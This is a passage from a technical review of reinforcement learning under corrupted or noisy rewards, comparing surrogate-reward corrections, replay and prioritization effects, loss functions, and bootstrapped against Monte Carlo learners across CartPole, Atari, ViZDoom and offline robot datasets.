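In CartPole at ω = 0.7, e₊ is 0.7 and e₋ is 0, because the true reward is never −1. An observed +1 then becomes 5.67, and an observed −1 stays at −1. The average is 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 × 1 = 1, which equals the true reward.

The correction makes individual rewards noisier. In this example, their standard deviation rises from 0.92 to 3.06, and it would grow without limit as e₊ + e₋ approached 1. Wang and colleagues prove that tabular Q-learning with surrogate rewards still converges to the true Q-function. For a related version of Q-learning, their bound on the number of samples is proportional to 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)², which is about 11 here.

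They also tested replacing rewards with sample averages. This has the opposite effect, reducing the noise but leaving the mean at −0.4. The scores at ω = 0.7 show whether the noise or the mean mattered more.

| Learner at ω = 0.7 | Noisy rewards | Averaged rewards | Surrogate rewards, known flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 56.6 | 71.1 | 177.6 |
| SARSA | 12.6 | 13.2 | 151.4 |
| DQN | 17.2 | 15.6 | 185.8 |
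| Dueling DQN | 11.8 | 14.7 | 195.2 |
| Cross-entropy method | 19.2 | 16.1 | 87.1 |

Averaging made little difference, but the surrogate rewards restored good scores despite their extra noise. The error in the mean reward therefore caused nearly all of the damage. The cross-entropy method, which doesn't bootstrap, also scored badly with the noisy rewards and recovered with the surrogate rewards, so neither effect depends on bootstrapping.

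The corrected runs also test zero-mean noise, because the errors remaining in the surrogate rewards average zero, with a standard deviation three times the size of the true reward. DQN still scored 185.8 out of 200, so it tolerated a lot of zero-mean noise in this short task with two actions.

At ω = 0.3, the surrogate rewards raised the cross-entropy method's score from 28.8 to 85.9, even though the noise had not changed which policy was best. In CartPole, the surrogate reward at this noise level equals 1.43 times the observed reward plus 0.43. The 0.43 is added at every step regardless of the noise, so the total reward reflects the number of steps more reliably. In the earlier example, the chance of ranking the 120-step policy below the 100-step policy falls from 28% to about 15%.

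Wang and colleagues also report good results when the learner has to estimate the flip rate. For each state-action pair, the learner treats the most common observed reward as the true one. This can't work at ω = 0.7 without further information, because the data look exactly as they would if the true reward were −1 and 30% of rewards had flipped to +1. The learner would take −1 as the true reward, and the correction would leave the objective reversed. Yet DQN scored 189.3 with estimated rates, so the learner must have had information that the published procedure leaves out, perhaps that the true reward in CartPole is +1.

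### Predicting the true reward

The surrogate reward depends only on the observed reward, although similar situations usually have similar true rewards. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) use this similarity in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*. They divide the possible rewards into intervals and train a second network, the critic, to predict how likely each interval is for a given state, action and next state. The learner then shifts the observed reward into the most likely interval. In CartPole with 30% of rewards flipped, +1 is the most likely reward everywhere, so a well-trained critic removes both the bias and the noise. With more than 50% flipped, it would choose −1 everywhere, but the published CartPole results stop at 40%.

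These results are more reliable than those of Wang and colleagues, because each score averages 50 runs of 50,000 steps. The version of CartPole they used allows up to 500 steps per episode. All the columns below are for DQN, and the standard errors range from 11 to 26.

| Share of rewards flipped | Uncorrected | Reward estimation | Surrogate reward, known flip rate | Distributional reward critic |
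|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 394 | 372 | 264 | 455 |
| 0.2 | 313 | 436 | 382 | 455 |
| 0.3 | 278 | 385 | 352 | 435 |
| 0.4 | 252 | 285 | 228 | 332 |

Uncorrected DQN lost 142 points between the lowest and highest noise levels. The best policy was the same at every level, so a reversed objective can't explain the loss.

Reward estimation, which Joshua Romoff and colleagues proposed in 2018, trains a network to predict the average observed reward. This reduces the noise but leaves the mean at 1 − 2ω. The method raised DQN's score by 123 points at ω = 0.2 and by 107 at ω = 0.3. Much of the damage at these levels therefore came from the noise rather than the smaller mean.

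It is unclear whether bootstrapping made the noise more harmful, because every learner in the table bootstraps. The standard deviation of the observed reward is 0.75 times its mean at ω = 0.1 and almost five times its mean at ω = 0.4, so learning would be harder at ω = 0.4 for a Monte Carlo learner too. Maximization bias could contribute to the harm, since both actions are often nearly equally good while the pole is close to upright. Running Double DQN on the same rewards would have been a simple way to check this.

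At ω = 0.1, the surrogate reward scored 264, much worse than the 394 scored without correction. In the earlier experiment, it had raised DQN's score at this level from 187.2 to 200.0. The corrected rewards are slightly less noisy relative to their mean than the uncorrected ones at ω = 0.1, so extra variance doesn't explain the poor result. Chen and colleagues note that the method also rescales its rewards, and that the scale strongly affects performance. The later result suggests that the surrogate reward's success in the first CartPole experiment depended partly on the training setup.

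### Large losses without Q-learning

Wang and colleagues used PPO rather than DQN for Atari games. PPO adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. It uses learned values to judge what to expect, so it involves some bootstrapping, but it never takes the maximum over estimated action values.

| Game score, PPO with uncorrected rewards | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.3 | ω = 0.7 |
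|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835 | 538 | 495 |
| Carnival | 1,239 | 920 | 380 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 | 2,600 | 127 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,709 | 1,110 | 492 |
| Seaquest | 849 | 409 | 0 |

Between ω = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, PPO lost between 26% and 71% of its score, a larger share than DQN lost in CartPole. The comparison says little about the algorithms, however, because the same flip rate does different things in the two tasks. The clipped rewards in these games are 0 or 1, and most steps bring 0. If both values flip with probability ω, a true reward of r becomes, on average,

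ω + (1 − 2ω) r

The constant ω is a bonus for every step the agent stays alive. At ω = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, an agent that survives without scoring observes a return of about 30. If it also scored a point every 50 steps, the true return would rise by about 2 but the observed return by only 0.8. A policy that avoids danger could therefore look better than one that takes risks to score. The docking robot that drove around forever had the same problem. At ω = 0.7, the average observed reward becomes 0.7 − 0.4r, so the agent does best by staying alive without scoring, which fits the score of 0 in Seaquest.

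Chen and colleagues found similarly large losses with PPO on simulated robots. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot has to run, they divided the rewards into 16 intervals and moved a share of them into other intervals at random. PPO's average score fell from 2,391 with 10% of the rewards moved to 165 with 70%. This version of PPO judges its actions by averaging n-step returns with a mean length of about 33 steps, so it relies much less on its own estimates than one-step Q-learning does. With the distributional reward critic, PPO still scored 2,250 at the highest noise level, so it could evidently learn the task well once the rewards were accurate.

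Some methods for training language models use no bootstrapped values. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics problems with one such method, which gives each complete answer a single reward and compares it with the rewards of other answers to the same problem. In one test, a simulated checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. The average share of correct answers on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it. With a version of the surrogate reward, it rose to 31.2%, but this version also skipped a normalization step that would have cancelled the correction, which may account for part of the gain. Tolerance of false rewards also varies between models. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B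 still performed reasonably well in mathematics when trained with spurious rewards, while Llama3.1-8B did not improve meaningfully. The benchmark results from Cai, Wang and colleagues are therefore not comparable with DQN's losses, but they show that training on false rewards can make a model worse even without bootstrapping.

### Bootstrapped and Monte Carlo targets in ViZDoom

The closest controlled comparison is in *TD or not TD* (Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2018). TD stands for temporal differencing, the general name for learning from bootstrapped targets. They used ViZDoom, a research platform based on the first-person shooter Doom. In their basic task, an agent walks through a maze, sees only what is in front of it, and collects health kits. It loses 6 units of health every eight steps, and each kit restores 20, up to a maximum of 100. An episode ends after 525 steps,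 and the agent's score is its average health at the end.

The Monte Carlo learner predicted undiscounted sums of observed rewards over several periods of up to 32 steps. The bootstrapped learners used n-step Q-learning with n = 5 or n = 20 and γ = 0.99. The networks differed only in the number of outputs, and all learners trained for 60 million steps in the same software framework. Amiranashvili and colleagues also tested A3C, which learns a policy directly and uses bootstrapped values to evaluate its actions.

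The paper compares two reward functions. The simple one gives +1 for each health kit the agent collects and 0 otherwise. The other is the change in health divided by 30, which is −0.2 on every eighth step and up to +0.67 for a kit. The paper describes this second reward as noisier, because health falls only on every eighth step and a kit adds less when the agent is already close to full health.

With the simple reward, the Monte Carlo learner, 20-step Q-learning and 20-step A3C scored within 4% of one another. With the health reward, the Monte Carlo learner stayed within 1% of its score with the simple reward, while the bootstrapped learners scored significantly worse, especially those with 5-step returns. Amiranashvili and colleagues conclude that Monte Carlo training is more robust to noisy rewards.

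This result fits the idea that bootstrapping amplifies reward noise, since the learners that bootstrapped more lost more relative to their own baselines. But the experiment did not add random errors to the reward. The network received the agent's health and the current time step as inputs, so it could in principle predict much of the variation in the health reward. The health reward also may not be the less accurate one, since the score itself measures health. The test shows how the learners respond to a less convenient reward function, which is not quite the same as an error in the reward signal.

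The learners also had different horizons. The longest Monte Carlo sum covered 32 steps, while the bootstrapped learners had an effective horizon of 100 steps, so a constant reward error would add up to about three times as much in their values even if bootstrapping amplified nothing. When Amiranashvili and colleagues extended the Monte Carlo learner's horizon beyond 32 steps, its performance fell, which they attribute to the high variance of long sums. The Monte Carlo learner's robustness may therefore come partly from its short horizon and not only from the absence of bootstrapping.

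With the health reward, this difference in horizon also changes what the learners have to predict. The reward is the change in health, so its 32-step sum is the health 32 steps later minus the current health. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is a weighted average of all future health minus the current health, and half of the weight falls more than 69 steps ahead. The longer horizon did not visibly harm the 20-step learners with the simple reward, so it could explain the losses only if health far in the future is harder to predict than the number of kits the agent will collect.

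The 5-step learners' large losses with the health reward may also have occurred because that reward was less direct, rather than because of noise. In a separate test with no additional noise, the kits took effect only after a delay. A delay of two steps reduced the scores of the Monte Carlo and 20-step learners by 8–12% but those of the 5-step learners by 30–40%.

Each result averages only three runs, and each run's score is the best of its 24 evaluations. Using the best evaluation hides any collapse later in training. If noisy rewards made a bootstrapped learner unstable, its best evaluation might still look good, and the comparison would understate the damage.

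An experimenter could test a network with both kinds of reward over the same horizon by giving the bootstrapped learner a separate output for each number of steps from 1 to 32. The target for the 32-step output would be the observed reward plus the 31-step estimate for the next state. The experimenter could then add random errors to the simple reward to see whether they harm this learner more than the Monte Carlo learner.

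Monte Carlo training did worse in some tasks. When the episode ended once the agent collected one kit, the Monte Carlo learner scored 43.3 and 20-step Q-learning 75.9. On Atari, the Monte Carlo learner did better in Seaquest (12,708 compared with 4,276) but much worse in Beam Rider (1,839 compared with 9,088), and it lost at Pong, where 20-step Q-learning won. An agent's designer might therefore prefer bootstrapping even if it amplifies reward noise.

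Amiranashvili and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo targets are better than bootstrapped targets for learning to interpret images because they do not contain the network's own errors. They tested this in a combat task by training the visual layers with each kind of target while a fixed policy chose the actions. They then froze those layers and trained new upper layers to play.

| Training of the visual layers | Score with 20-step Q-learning on top | Score with Monte Carlo learning on top |
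|---|---|---|
| 20-step Q-learning | 18.0 | 19.9 |
| Monte Carlo | 31.8 | 35.2 |

The choice of target for the visual layers made a much larger difference than the choice for the upper layers. The same policy collected the data for both sets of visual layers, so differences in exploration can't explain the gap. A network that only predicted the 32-step sum did almost as well as the Monte Carlo learner, so the latter's extra outputs were not the main reason either. The difference in horizon could still explain the gap. The rewards contained no errors, so the experiment didn't test the effect of reward noise. If bootstrapping does amplify reward noise in deep networks, it could do so by making the network learn poorer visual features, an effect that experiments with tabular learners can't detect.

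## What a replay buffer does with corrupted rewards

Each time DQN samples a transition with a corrupted reward from its replay buffer, it trains on the same wrong number, so replaying the transition doesn't average the error away. Averaging out the error requires other rewards from the same state and action, or a network that treats similar states alike.

### One false reward

Suppose the robot's dust sensor reports 1 gram on a clean floor, and the transition enters a buffer that holds a million transitions. DQN makes one update for every four new transitions, so it makes 250,000 updates before this transition drops out. Each update draws 32 transitions at random, which gives an average of 250,000 × 32 / 1,000,000 = 8 draws per transition. About 95% of transitions are drawn between 3 and 13 times, and about one in 3,000 is never drawn.

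The average number of times a transition is replayed doesn't depend on the size of the buffer. In a buffer of 100,000 transitions, each one is ten times as likely to enter a given batch as in a buffer of one million, but it stays a tenth as long. The average is the batch size times the replay ratio, which *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) defines as the number of gradient updates per new transition. DQN uses batches of 32 and a replay ratio of 1/4, so it replays each transition 8 times on average.

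Suppose a tabular learner has stored 100 transitions with the same state and action. All the true rewards are 0, but one stored reward is a false 1. The estimate hovers around the average stored reward, 0.01, whether the learner replays each transition eight times or eighty. Only more visits to that state and action would bring it closer to 0. If every reward had independent noise, counting all eight draws of each transition as new samples would underestimate the error of the average by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

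When a network learns from pixels, the buffer may hold only one example of a given screen. If that example's reward is false and the network assigns nearly the same value to 100 similar screens, the other 99 rewards dilute the error, much as in tabular Q-learning. A network flexible enough to treat the screen separately can fit the false reward exactly, and it gets closer to doing so each time the example is replayed. Larger networks and higher replay ratios could therefore make a false reward more harmful.

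### How the error reaches earlier states

Training on the false transition raises the estimated value of the action the robot took, and the next refresh copies that error into the target network. If that action now has the highest estimate in its state, the target for the preceding transition is too high by γ times the error.

With a refresh every 10,000 steps, the false reward stays in the buffer for 100 refreshes. But to carry the error back one screen, DQN also has to draw the preceding transition, and it draws any particular transition only once per 125,000 steps on average. If every screen occurred once and the network did not generalize, the error would reach only about seven earlier screens before the false reward left the buffer.

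The error spreads faster if many stored transitions lead to the same state, because DQN then samples at least one of them in almost every refresh interval. But the buffer usually also holds more transitions out of that state, and their correct rewards dilute the error. A corrupted reward probably does the most harm when it follows an action that the agent rarely takes in a state it often reaches, because many targets then depend on a value that few rewards can correct.

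The error caused by a false reward remains in the network after the reward leaves the buffer. Training on other transitions with the same state and action moves the estimate back toward the correct value. Without those transitions, a Q-table would keep the wrong value until the agent next took that action in that state, and earlier states would keep learning from it. A network would change the value only as a side effect of training on other states.

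Part of the error may still be moving through earlier states after the learner has corrected its estimate for the falsely rewarded action. In a table that fits all its targets between refreshes, each refresh moves the remaining error back one state and multiplies it by 0.99. If the route has a first state, the error eventually passes it and disappears. In a loop, the error takes 69 refreshes, or 690,000 steps, to halve. A Monte Carlo learner with the same buffer would include the false reward in the stored returns of all earlier steps at once, and those returns would leave the buffer when the false reward did. Bootstrapping therefore makes the error reach earlier states later and can make it last longer.

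### Replaying the largest errors more often

Prioritized replay draws a transition more often if its temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between its target and the current estimate, was large when the learner last used it. In *Prioritized Experience Replay*, Tom Schaul and colleagues make the chance of drawing a transition with TD error δ proportional to |δ|^α, with α = 0.6. A transition with ten times the usual error is therefore drawn about four times as often. If its error stays that large, it is drawn about 32 times, compared with 8 for a transition with the usual error.

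To limit the resulting bias, the method multiplies each update by an importance weight proportional to the sampling probability raised to the power −β. β rises from 0.4 to 1 during training. Before the weights are normalized, those 32 draws have the effect of about 18 ordinary draws at β = 0.4 and of eight at β = 1.

Schaul and colleagues warn that noisy rewards can make the TD error a poor guide to which transitions to replay, and that bootstrapping can exacerbate the problem because errors in the estimated values act as further noise. Their warning concerns greedy prioritized replay, which always replays the transition with the largest error, and they introduced random sampling partly to avoid this weakness. They did not test the effect with noisy rewards. Their Atari games were nearly deterministic, and they clipped both rewards and TD errors.

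It is also unclear whether priorities would be better without bootstrapping. A Monte Carlo return includes the noise from every later reward, so one false reward would give all earlier transitions in the episode a large error and a high priority. The remark is more convincing as a comparison with targets that use perfect next-state values.

### Prioritized replay with rare, large rewards

*Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) uses a small task to show how noise distorts replay priorities. The agent chooses once between a safe action that gives a reward of 2 and a risky one that gives 100 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The risky action's average reward is only 1, but a reward of 100 produces a huge TD error, so the learner replays that outcome too often.

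If the priorities always match the current errors, the estimate q for the risky action settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

0.01 (100 − q)^k = 0.99 q^k, where k = 1 + α(1 − β)

At α = 0.6, this gives q = 5.4 with no importance correction, 3.3 at β = 0.4, 2.0 at β = 0.7, and 1, the correct value, at β = 1. The agent should therefore prefer the risky action until β reaches about 0.7. The experiment fits this calculation. Averaged over training, the agent chose correctly 61% of the time with prioritized replay and 98% with uniform replay. By the end of training, it chose correctly every time with either method.

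Each episode ends after one reward, so the targets contain no estimated values. The distortion comes entirely from the sampling, and a Monte Carlo learner with the same priorities would have it too.

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof also tested deep networks on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. During training, they lowered each positive reward by 30 with probability 0.02 and otherwise raised it by 0.61, which leaves the mean unchanged. The table shows average scores over training, measured with the correct rewards in five runs per game. All the learners use Double DQN targets.

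| Game | Uniform replay | Prioritized replay | Prioritized replay with SAMPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

Their remedy, SAMPLE, uses the priorities only to choose a group of transitions with the same action and similar screens, then draws one of that group at random. Outliers are therefore replayed as often as they occur in the buffer. SAMPLE restored most of the lost performance, but it did not clearly outperform uniform replay in any of the games, and uniform replay was better in Freeway. With this kind of noise, the simplest remedy may be not to prioritize. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof chose the learning rates using correct rewards, so further tuning might have helped prioritized replay.

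They also tried averaging the targets of all stored transitions with the same state and action, which replay alone does not do. This worked in small tasks, but like the trimmed means for tabular learners, it needs repeated visits, and images rarely repeat exactly. On the grid game FrozenLake, averaging over more transitions made each target less noisy but did not consistently improve learning.

### Separating noise from what the learner can still learn

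The average squared TD error is the sum of the variance of the targets, which further training can't remove, and the squared distance between the estimate and the targets' mean. In the example with the risky action, an estimate of 1 still has an average squared error of 99, all of which comes from chance. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates both parts with an ensemble of networks and favours transitions with much left to learn relative to their noise. The method outperformed prioritized baselines on Atari, but Atari is a standard benchmark, so the gain may have little to do with false rewards.

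Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, took a simpler approach and based the priorities on a learned estimate of the average TD error. They tested it by having a network evaluate a fixed random policy on a chain of states with a single reward at the end, to which they added skewed noise with a mean of zero. The noise hurt the performance of a naive form of prioritization without importance weights. Averaging the TD errors helped, but the 2015 method was even more robust, probably because it uses importance weights and mixes in some uniform draws.

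Panahi and colleagues also came close to testing the remark about bootstrapping. With correct rewards on a 50-state chain, naive prioritization made a network's value errors rise sharply early in training, but not those of a tabular learner. Refreshing the target network every 100 or 500 steps, instead of at every step, reduced the rise. They suggest that the learner replays the rewarded transition too often, which inflates the values of nearby states and creates more large errors to replay. This is evidence that bootstrapping can make prioritization worse in a network, as the divergence rates on Atari also suggested, but the experiment didn't include noisy rewards.

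None of these remedies would correct for a sensor that always reads too high by the same amount, because a constant error adds no noise to the targets.

### What the loss function does with an outlier

The effect of reward noise also depends on how the learner penalizes errors. Minimizing squared error gives the mean of the targets. DQN clips the error term to between −1 and 1, which corresponds to the Huber loss and limits the influence of any single target. For the risky action above, Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof calculate a Huber estimate of 1/99, compared with a mean of 1. The Huber estimate is much better if the rewards of 100 are false and the true reward is always 0, but it misses almost all of the action's value if they are genuine.

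The Huber loss can turn skewed zero-mean noise into a bias, and bootstrapping can then amplify that bias. With the noise from the MinAtar test, the Huber estimate for a single noisy reward is 0.59 too high, because it includes the frequent rise of 0.61 but little of the rare drop of 30. Suppose a tabular learner evaluates a fixed path on which every step gives such a reward, with no discounting or reward clipping.

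| Rewarded steps on the path | Value error at the start, bootstrapped | Value error at the start, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 59 | 0.3 |

The bootstrapped learner gives the outlier little weight at every step, and the resulting bias adds up over 100 steps. The Monte Carlo learner applies the loss once, to the whole sum, and a typical sum of 100 rewards contains two outliers. At other path lengths, the Monte Carlo learner's error can reach about 20, but it doesn't keep growing as the path gets longer. With squared error, neither learner would have a lasting bias. DQN's reward clipping would also prevent most of this effect, because it changes the outlier to −1 before the learner computes the error.

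### Noisy Atari rewards and classification losses

Another option is to treat value estimation as classification. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) divide the range of possible values, from −10 to 10, into 51 intervals and train the network to output a probability for each. The estimated value is the probability-weighted average of the intervals' values. Their preferred version, HL-Gauss, spreads each target over about six neighbouring intervals in a bell curve and uses the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from target ones. With unlimited data and targets inside the range, this gives nearly the same mean as squared error. The hope is that the network will overfit less to individual noisy targets.

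One experiment tested this by adding a random number between 0 and η to each stored reward in a fixed set of recorded Atari transitions. This noise has a nonzero mean. The table shows what it adds at γ = 0.99.

| Noise level η | Average added to each reward | Standard deviation | Average added to the value of an endless run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50 |

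Farebrother and colleagues plot the scores but don't list them. HL-Gauss loses performance more slowly than squared error as η rises. They attribute this to less overfitting, which is plausible. At η = 1.0, the noise has about the same standard deviation as HL-Gauss's bell curve, so the curves for a noisy target and an average one overlap considerably.

But the added reward also acts as a bonus for staying alive, just as flipped rewards gave PPO a return for surviving without scoring. At the two higher noise levels, this bonus can add up to more than 10, the upper limit of HL-Gauss's usual value range. Squared error has no such limit. The limit could protect the network from very large values, or it could make good actions harder to tell apart. Noise centred on zero would have separated the effect of randomness from the effect of the bonus.

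The description also leaves unclear whether each stored reward kept the same noise throughout training. If the dataset held a tenth of a full DQN run, or about 5 million transitions per game, the usual 6.25 million updates with batches of 32 would draw each transition about 40 times. A network could memorize fixed noise over that many draws, but noise resampled on every draw would largely average out.

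Both losses used bootstrapped targets, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of bootstrapping. In a separate test with unaltered rewards, Farebrother and colleagues replaced Q-learning with SARSA, which has no maximum in its target, and most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. SARSA also bootstraps, so the advantage in that test seems to depend on the maximum or on the changing policy it produces. Training networks with each loss on Monte Carlo returns from the same noisy dataset would show whether HL-Gauss's tolerance of reward noise depends on bootstrapping.

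### Varying the buffer under corrupted rewards

No published experiment appears to vary the buffer size, the replay ratio or the target-refresh interval while corrupting the rewards. With correct rewards, *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017) found that buffers can be too small or too large. *Deep Double Q-learning* reports that its method works better at a replay ratio of 1/8 than at 1/4, but the lower ratio does not help Double DQN. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) varied DQN's buffer from 100 to a million transitions and found that buffer size affects robustness, which it tested by changing the image, not the reward.

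*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) reports the closest test. The researchers trained Soft Actor-Critic, a bootstrapped method for continuous actions, on three simulated movement tasks at replay ratios of 1, 4 and 8, with noise in the observations or the actions. They reasoned that zero-mean noise averages out only if the learner weights early and late samples equally. A network that gradually loses its ability to learn may give early samples too much weight. Resetting the network every 200,000 steps helped on the two harder tasks, and the advantage grew with the observation noise. But the main comparisons use the best replay ratio for each method, so they don't show whether more replay makes noise more harmful. Observation noise also hides the true state from the agent, so the benefit of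 resets may not carry over to false rewards.

A direct experiment could train DQN at several replay ratios under two conditions. In one, the buffer would store each noisy reward and reuse it at every draw. In the other, it would store the true reward and add fresh noise from the same distribution at every draw. The conditions differ only in whether the noise repeats, so a gap between them that widened with the replay ratio would measure the harm from repetition. Running both conditions with Monte Carlo targets as well would show whether bootstrapping increases that harm. Those runs would need to store each episode's individual rewards and recompute the return at every draw, because a stored return would keep its noise fixed.

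A larger buffer holds both more transitions and older ones, so the effect of buffer size alone is hard to interpret. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* separates the two by independently varying the number of transitions and the age of the oldest policy that generated them. More transitions should dilute each false reward, while greater age would keep it in training longer. An experiment could also vary the target network's refresh interval separately, say from 1,000 to 100,000 steps. If the target network only delays reward errors, a longer interval should postpone the damage without reducing it.

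## Deep learners trained on fixed datasets with corrupted rewards

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset, with no new interaction. It allows a cleaner test than the online comparisons in CartPole and ViZDoom, because every learner receives the same transitions with the same corrupted rewards. Researchers can then run the trained policies in the task and compare the true rewards they earn.

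A fixed dataset adds a source of error besides the corrupted rewards, because the bootstrapped target uses the value of the learner's preferred next action, which may not occur in the data. The network then has to extrapolate that value, and the learner tends to prefer actions whose extrapolated values are too high. An offline learner can't correct these values by trying the actions. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded actions or use pessimism, assigning low values to whatever the data cover poorly. Because they do this in different ways, two learners that both bootstrap can respond very differently to the same false rewards.

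### Three robots and four kinds of corruption

In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used recordings of three simulated robots that have to run or hop forward. Another learner collected the recorded experience while it was still improving, so the quality varies. The researchers replaced the reward in 30% of the transitions with a random number between −30 and 30. They chose this wide range because offline learners tend to tolerate small random errors in the reward. In a separate test, they reversed the sign of 30% of the rewards.

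Neither change alters the best policy, because both multiply the mean reward by a positive constant. The random replacements average zero, so the mean observed reward is 0.7 times the true one. Reversing signs makes it 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true one. The harm must therefore come from noise. With random replacement, a true reward of 3 produces observed rewards that average 2.1 with a standard deviation of about 9.6.

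The noise also stays fixed throughout training. Training uses 3 million batches of 256 transitions, and each robot's dataset has 202,000 to 402,000 transitions, so a learner draws each one about 1,900 to 3,800 times, compared with eight times in DQN. A flexible network could memorize these errors instead of averaging them out, as it could with the noise in stored Atari rewards.

The actions are continuous joint movements, so the learners cannot list them all as DQN does, and a separate policy network chooses them. Behaviour cloning and the Decision Transformer do not bootstrap. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards, while the Decision Transformer learns from the sums of rewards in the recordings. The other learners bootstrap. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of actions outside the data. EDAC and MSG train an ensemble of value networks and use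 a low estimate where the networks disagree. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns its values only from recorded actions, and Robust IQL is Yang and colleagues' variant of it.

The table averages the scores over the three robots, with four runs per robot. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert.

| Learner | False rewards | False states | False actions | False next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
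| Behaviour cloning | 23.8 | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 |
| EDAC | 15.2 | 1.0 | 77.1 | 0.7 |
| MSG | 20.3 | 2.1 | 38.3 | 7.2 |
| CQL | 57.6 | 23.7 | 50.8 | 9.9 |
| IQL | 59.1 | 33.5 | 63.3 | 18.6 |
| Robust IQL | 70.5 | 39.4 | 72.7 | 57.6 |
| Decision Transformer | 60.9 | 51.1 | 20.7 | 51.1 |

With false rewards, the bootstrapped learners scored from 15 to 71, and the Decision Transformer was in the upper part of that range. Something other than bootstrapping must cause most of this spread. For example, MSG scored 20.3 with false rewards, while a version that gives less weight to uncertain transitions but still bootstraps scored 55.6.

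False next states, which Yang and colleagues call dynamics corruption, harmed CQL and IQL far more than false rewards did. They found that false rewards hardly changed the distribution of IQL's targets, while false next states produced many extreme targets. This fits Maity and Mitra's tabular bounds, which grow faster with the effective horizon for false states than for false rewards. However, the amounts of corruption in the columns can't be compared directly, because the state and action errors were at most one standard deviation of the recorded values, while the reward errors were up to 30.

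### Why implicit Q-learning held up

IQL learns a value Q(s, a) for each recorded action and a value V(s) for each state. The target for Q is r + γV(s′), so IQL bootstraps, but it never needs the value of an unrecorded action. It fits V to the Q-values of the recorded actions with a lopsided squared error, weighted 0.7 where Q is above V and 0.3 where Q is below it. If a state has two equally common actions worth 0 and 1, V settles at 0.7, because 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.3 × 0.7. The weighting therefore moves V towards the value of the better action without taking a maximum over all actions.

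The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − V)), where β = 3. In the example, the better action gets about 20 times the weight of the worse one. A false reward can make IQL imitate the wrong recorded action, but is unlikely to make it choose an action unlike any in the data.

Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's robustness mainly to this imitation step. In one test, they kept IQL's value learning but trained the policy to choose the action with the highest Q-value. The score fell almost to zero, below that of behaviour cloning. Dropping the lopsided fit but keeping the weighted imitation did less damage. Both versions bootstrap, so how a policy uses its values can matter more than whether they were learned by bootstrapping.

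The test corrupted states, actions, rewards and next states together, so it doesn't show that imitation protects against false rewards in particular. A policy that is free to choose any action could also fail offline with perfect data. Imitation alone doesn't explain the results of the main experiment either. Under random false rewards, CQL came within two points of IQL, although its policy seeks high values instead of imitating. SQL, another method with weighted imitation, scored only 42.6. When the signs of the rewards were reversed, SQL led the three with 59.6, followed by IQL with 57.8 and CQL with 38.3.

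Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much true return IQL can lose. The part due to corruption is

2R_max √(Mζ/N) / (1 − γ)²

Here R_max is the largest reward, ζ/N is the average amount of corruption per transition, and M measures how poorly the data cover the policy that IQL tries to imitate. At γ = 0.99, no policy can lose more than 200R_max, so the bound is informative only if Mζ/N is below 0.0001. The proof also assumes that IQL has already learned the optimal state values, so it leaves out the step in which bootstrapping could amplify a reward error.

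Robust IQL rescales the states, uses a low estimate from an ensemble of Q-functions, and replaces squared error with the Huber loss. The Huber loss helps most when rewards or next states are false. Suppose the network averages over many similar transitions with a true reward of 3, and the next states' values don't vary. Squared error gives the mean of 2.1, but a Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives about 2.96, because it limits how far each false reward can pull the estimate, and the false rewards then pull it up and down almost equally. Part of Robust IQL's 11-point lead over IQL may come from tuning, since Yang and colleagues chose its extra settings separately for each robot and kind of corruption.

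Several of the other learners got much worse during training. Yang and colleagues suggest that bootstrapped updates accumulate errors along the trajectory, especially when the data are corrupt. But Robust IQL also uses bootstrapped updates and remained stable, so bootstrapping alone is not enough to cause the decline.

IQL did much worse in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must get through a maze and is rewarded only for reaching the goal. With 20% of the rewards replaced, IQL averaged 5.6 over four datasets, compared with 49.0 when the same share of actions was false. Robust IQL averaged 33.0 with false rewards. A single false reward of 30 can make an ordinary corridor look better than the goal, so sparse rewards may be especially vulnerable. The Decision Transformer scored zero with every kind of corruption, so avoiding bootstrapping didn't help here, though the Decision Transformer may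 have been unable to solve these mazes even with clean data.

### Learning from recorded returns

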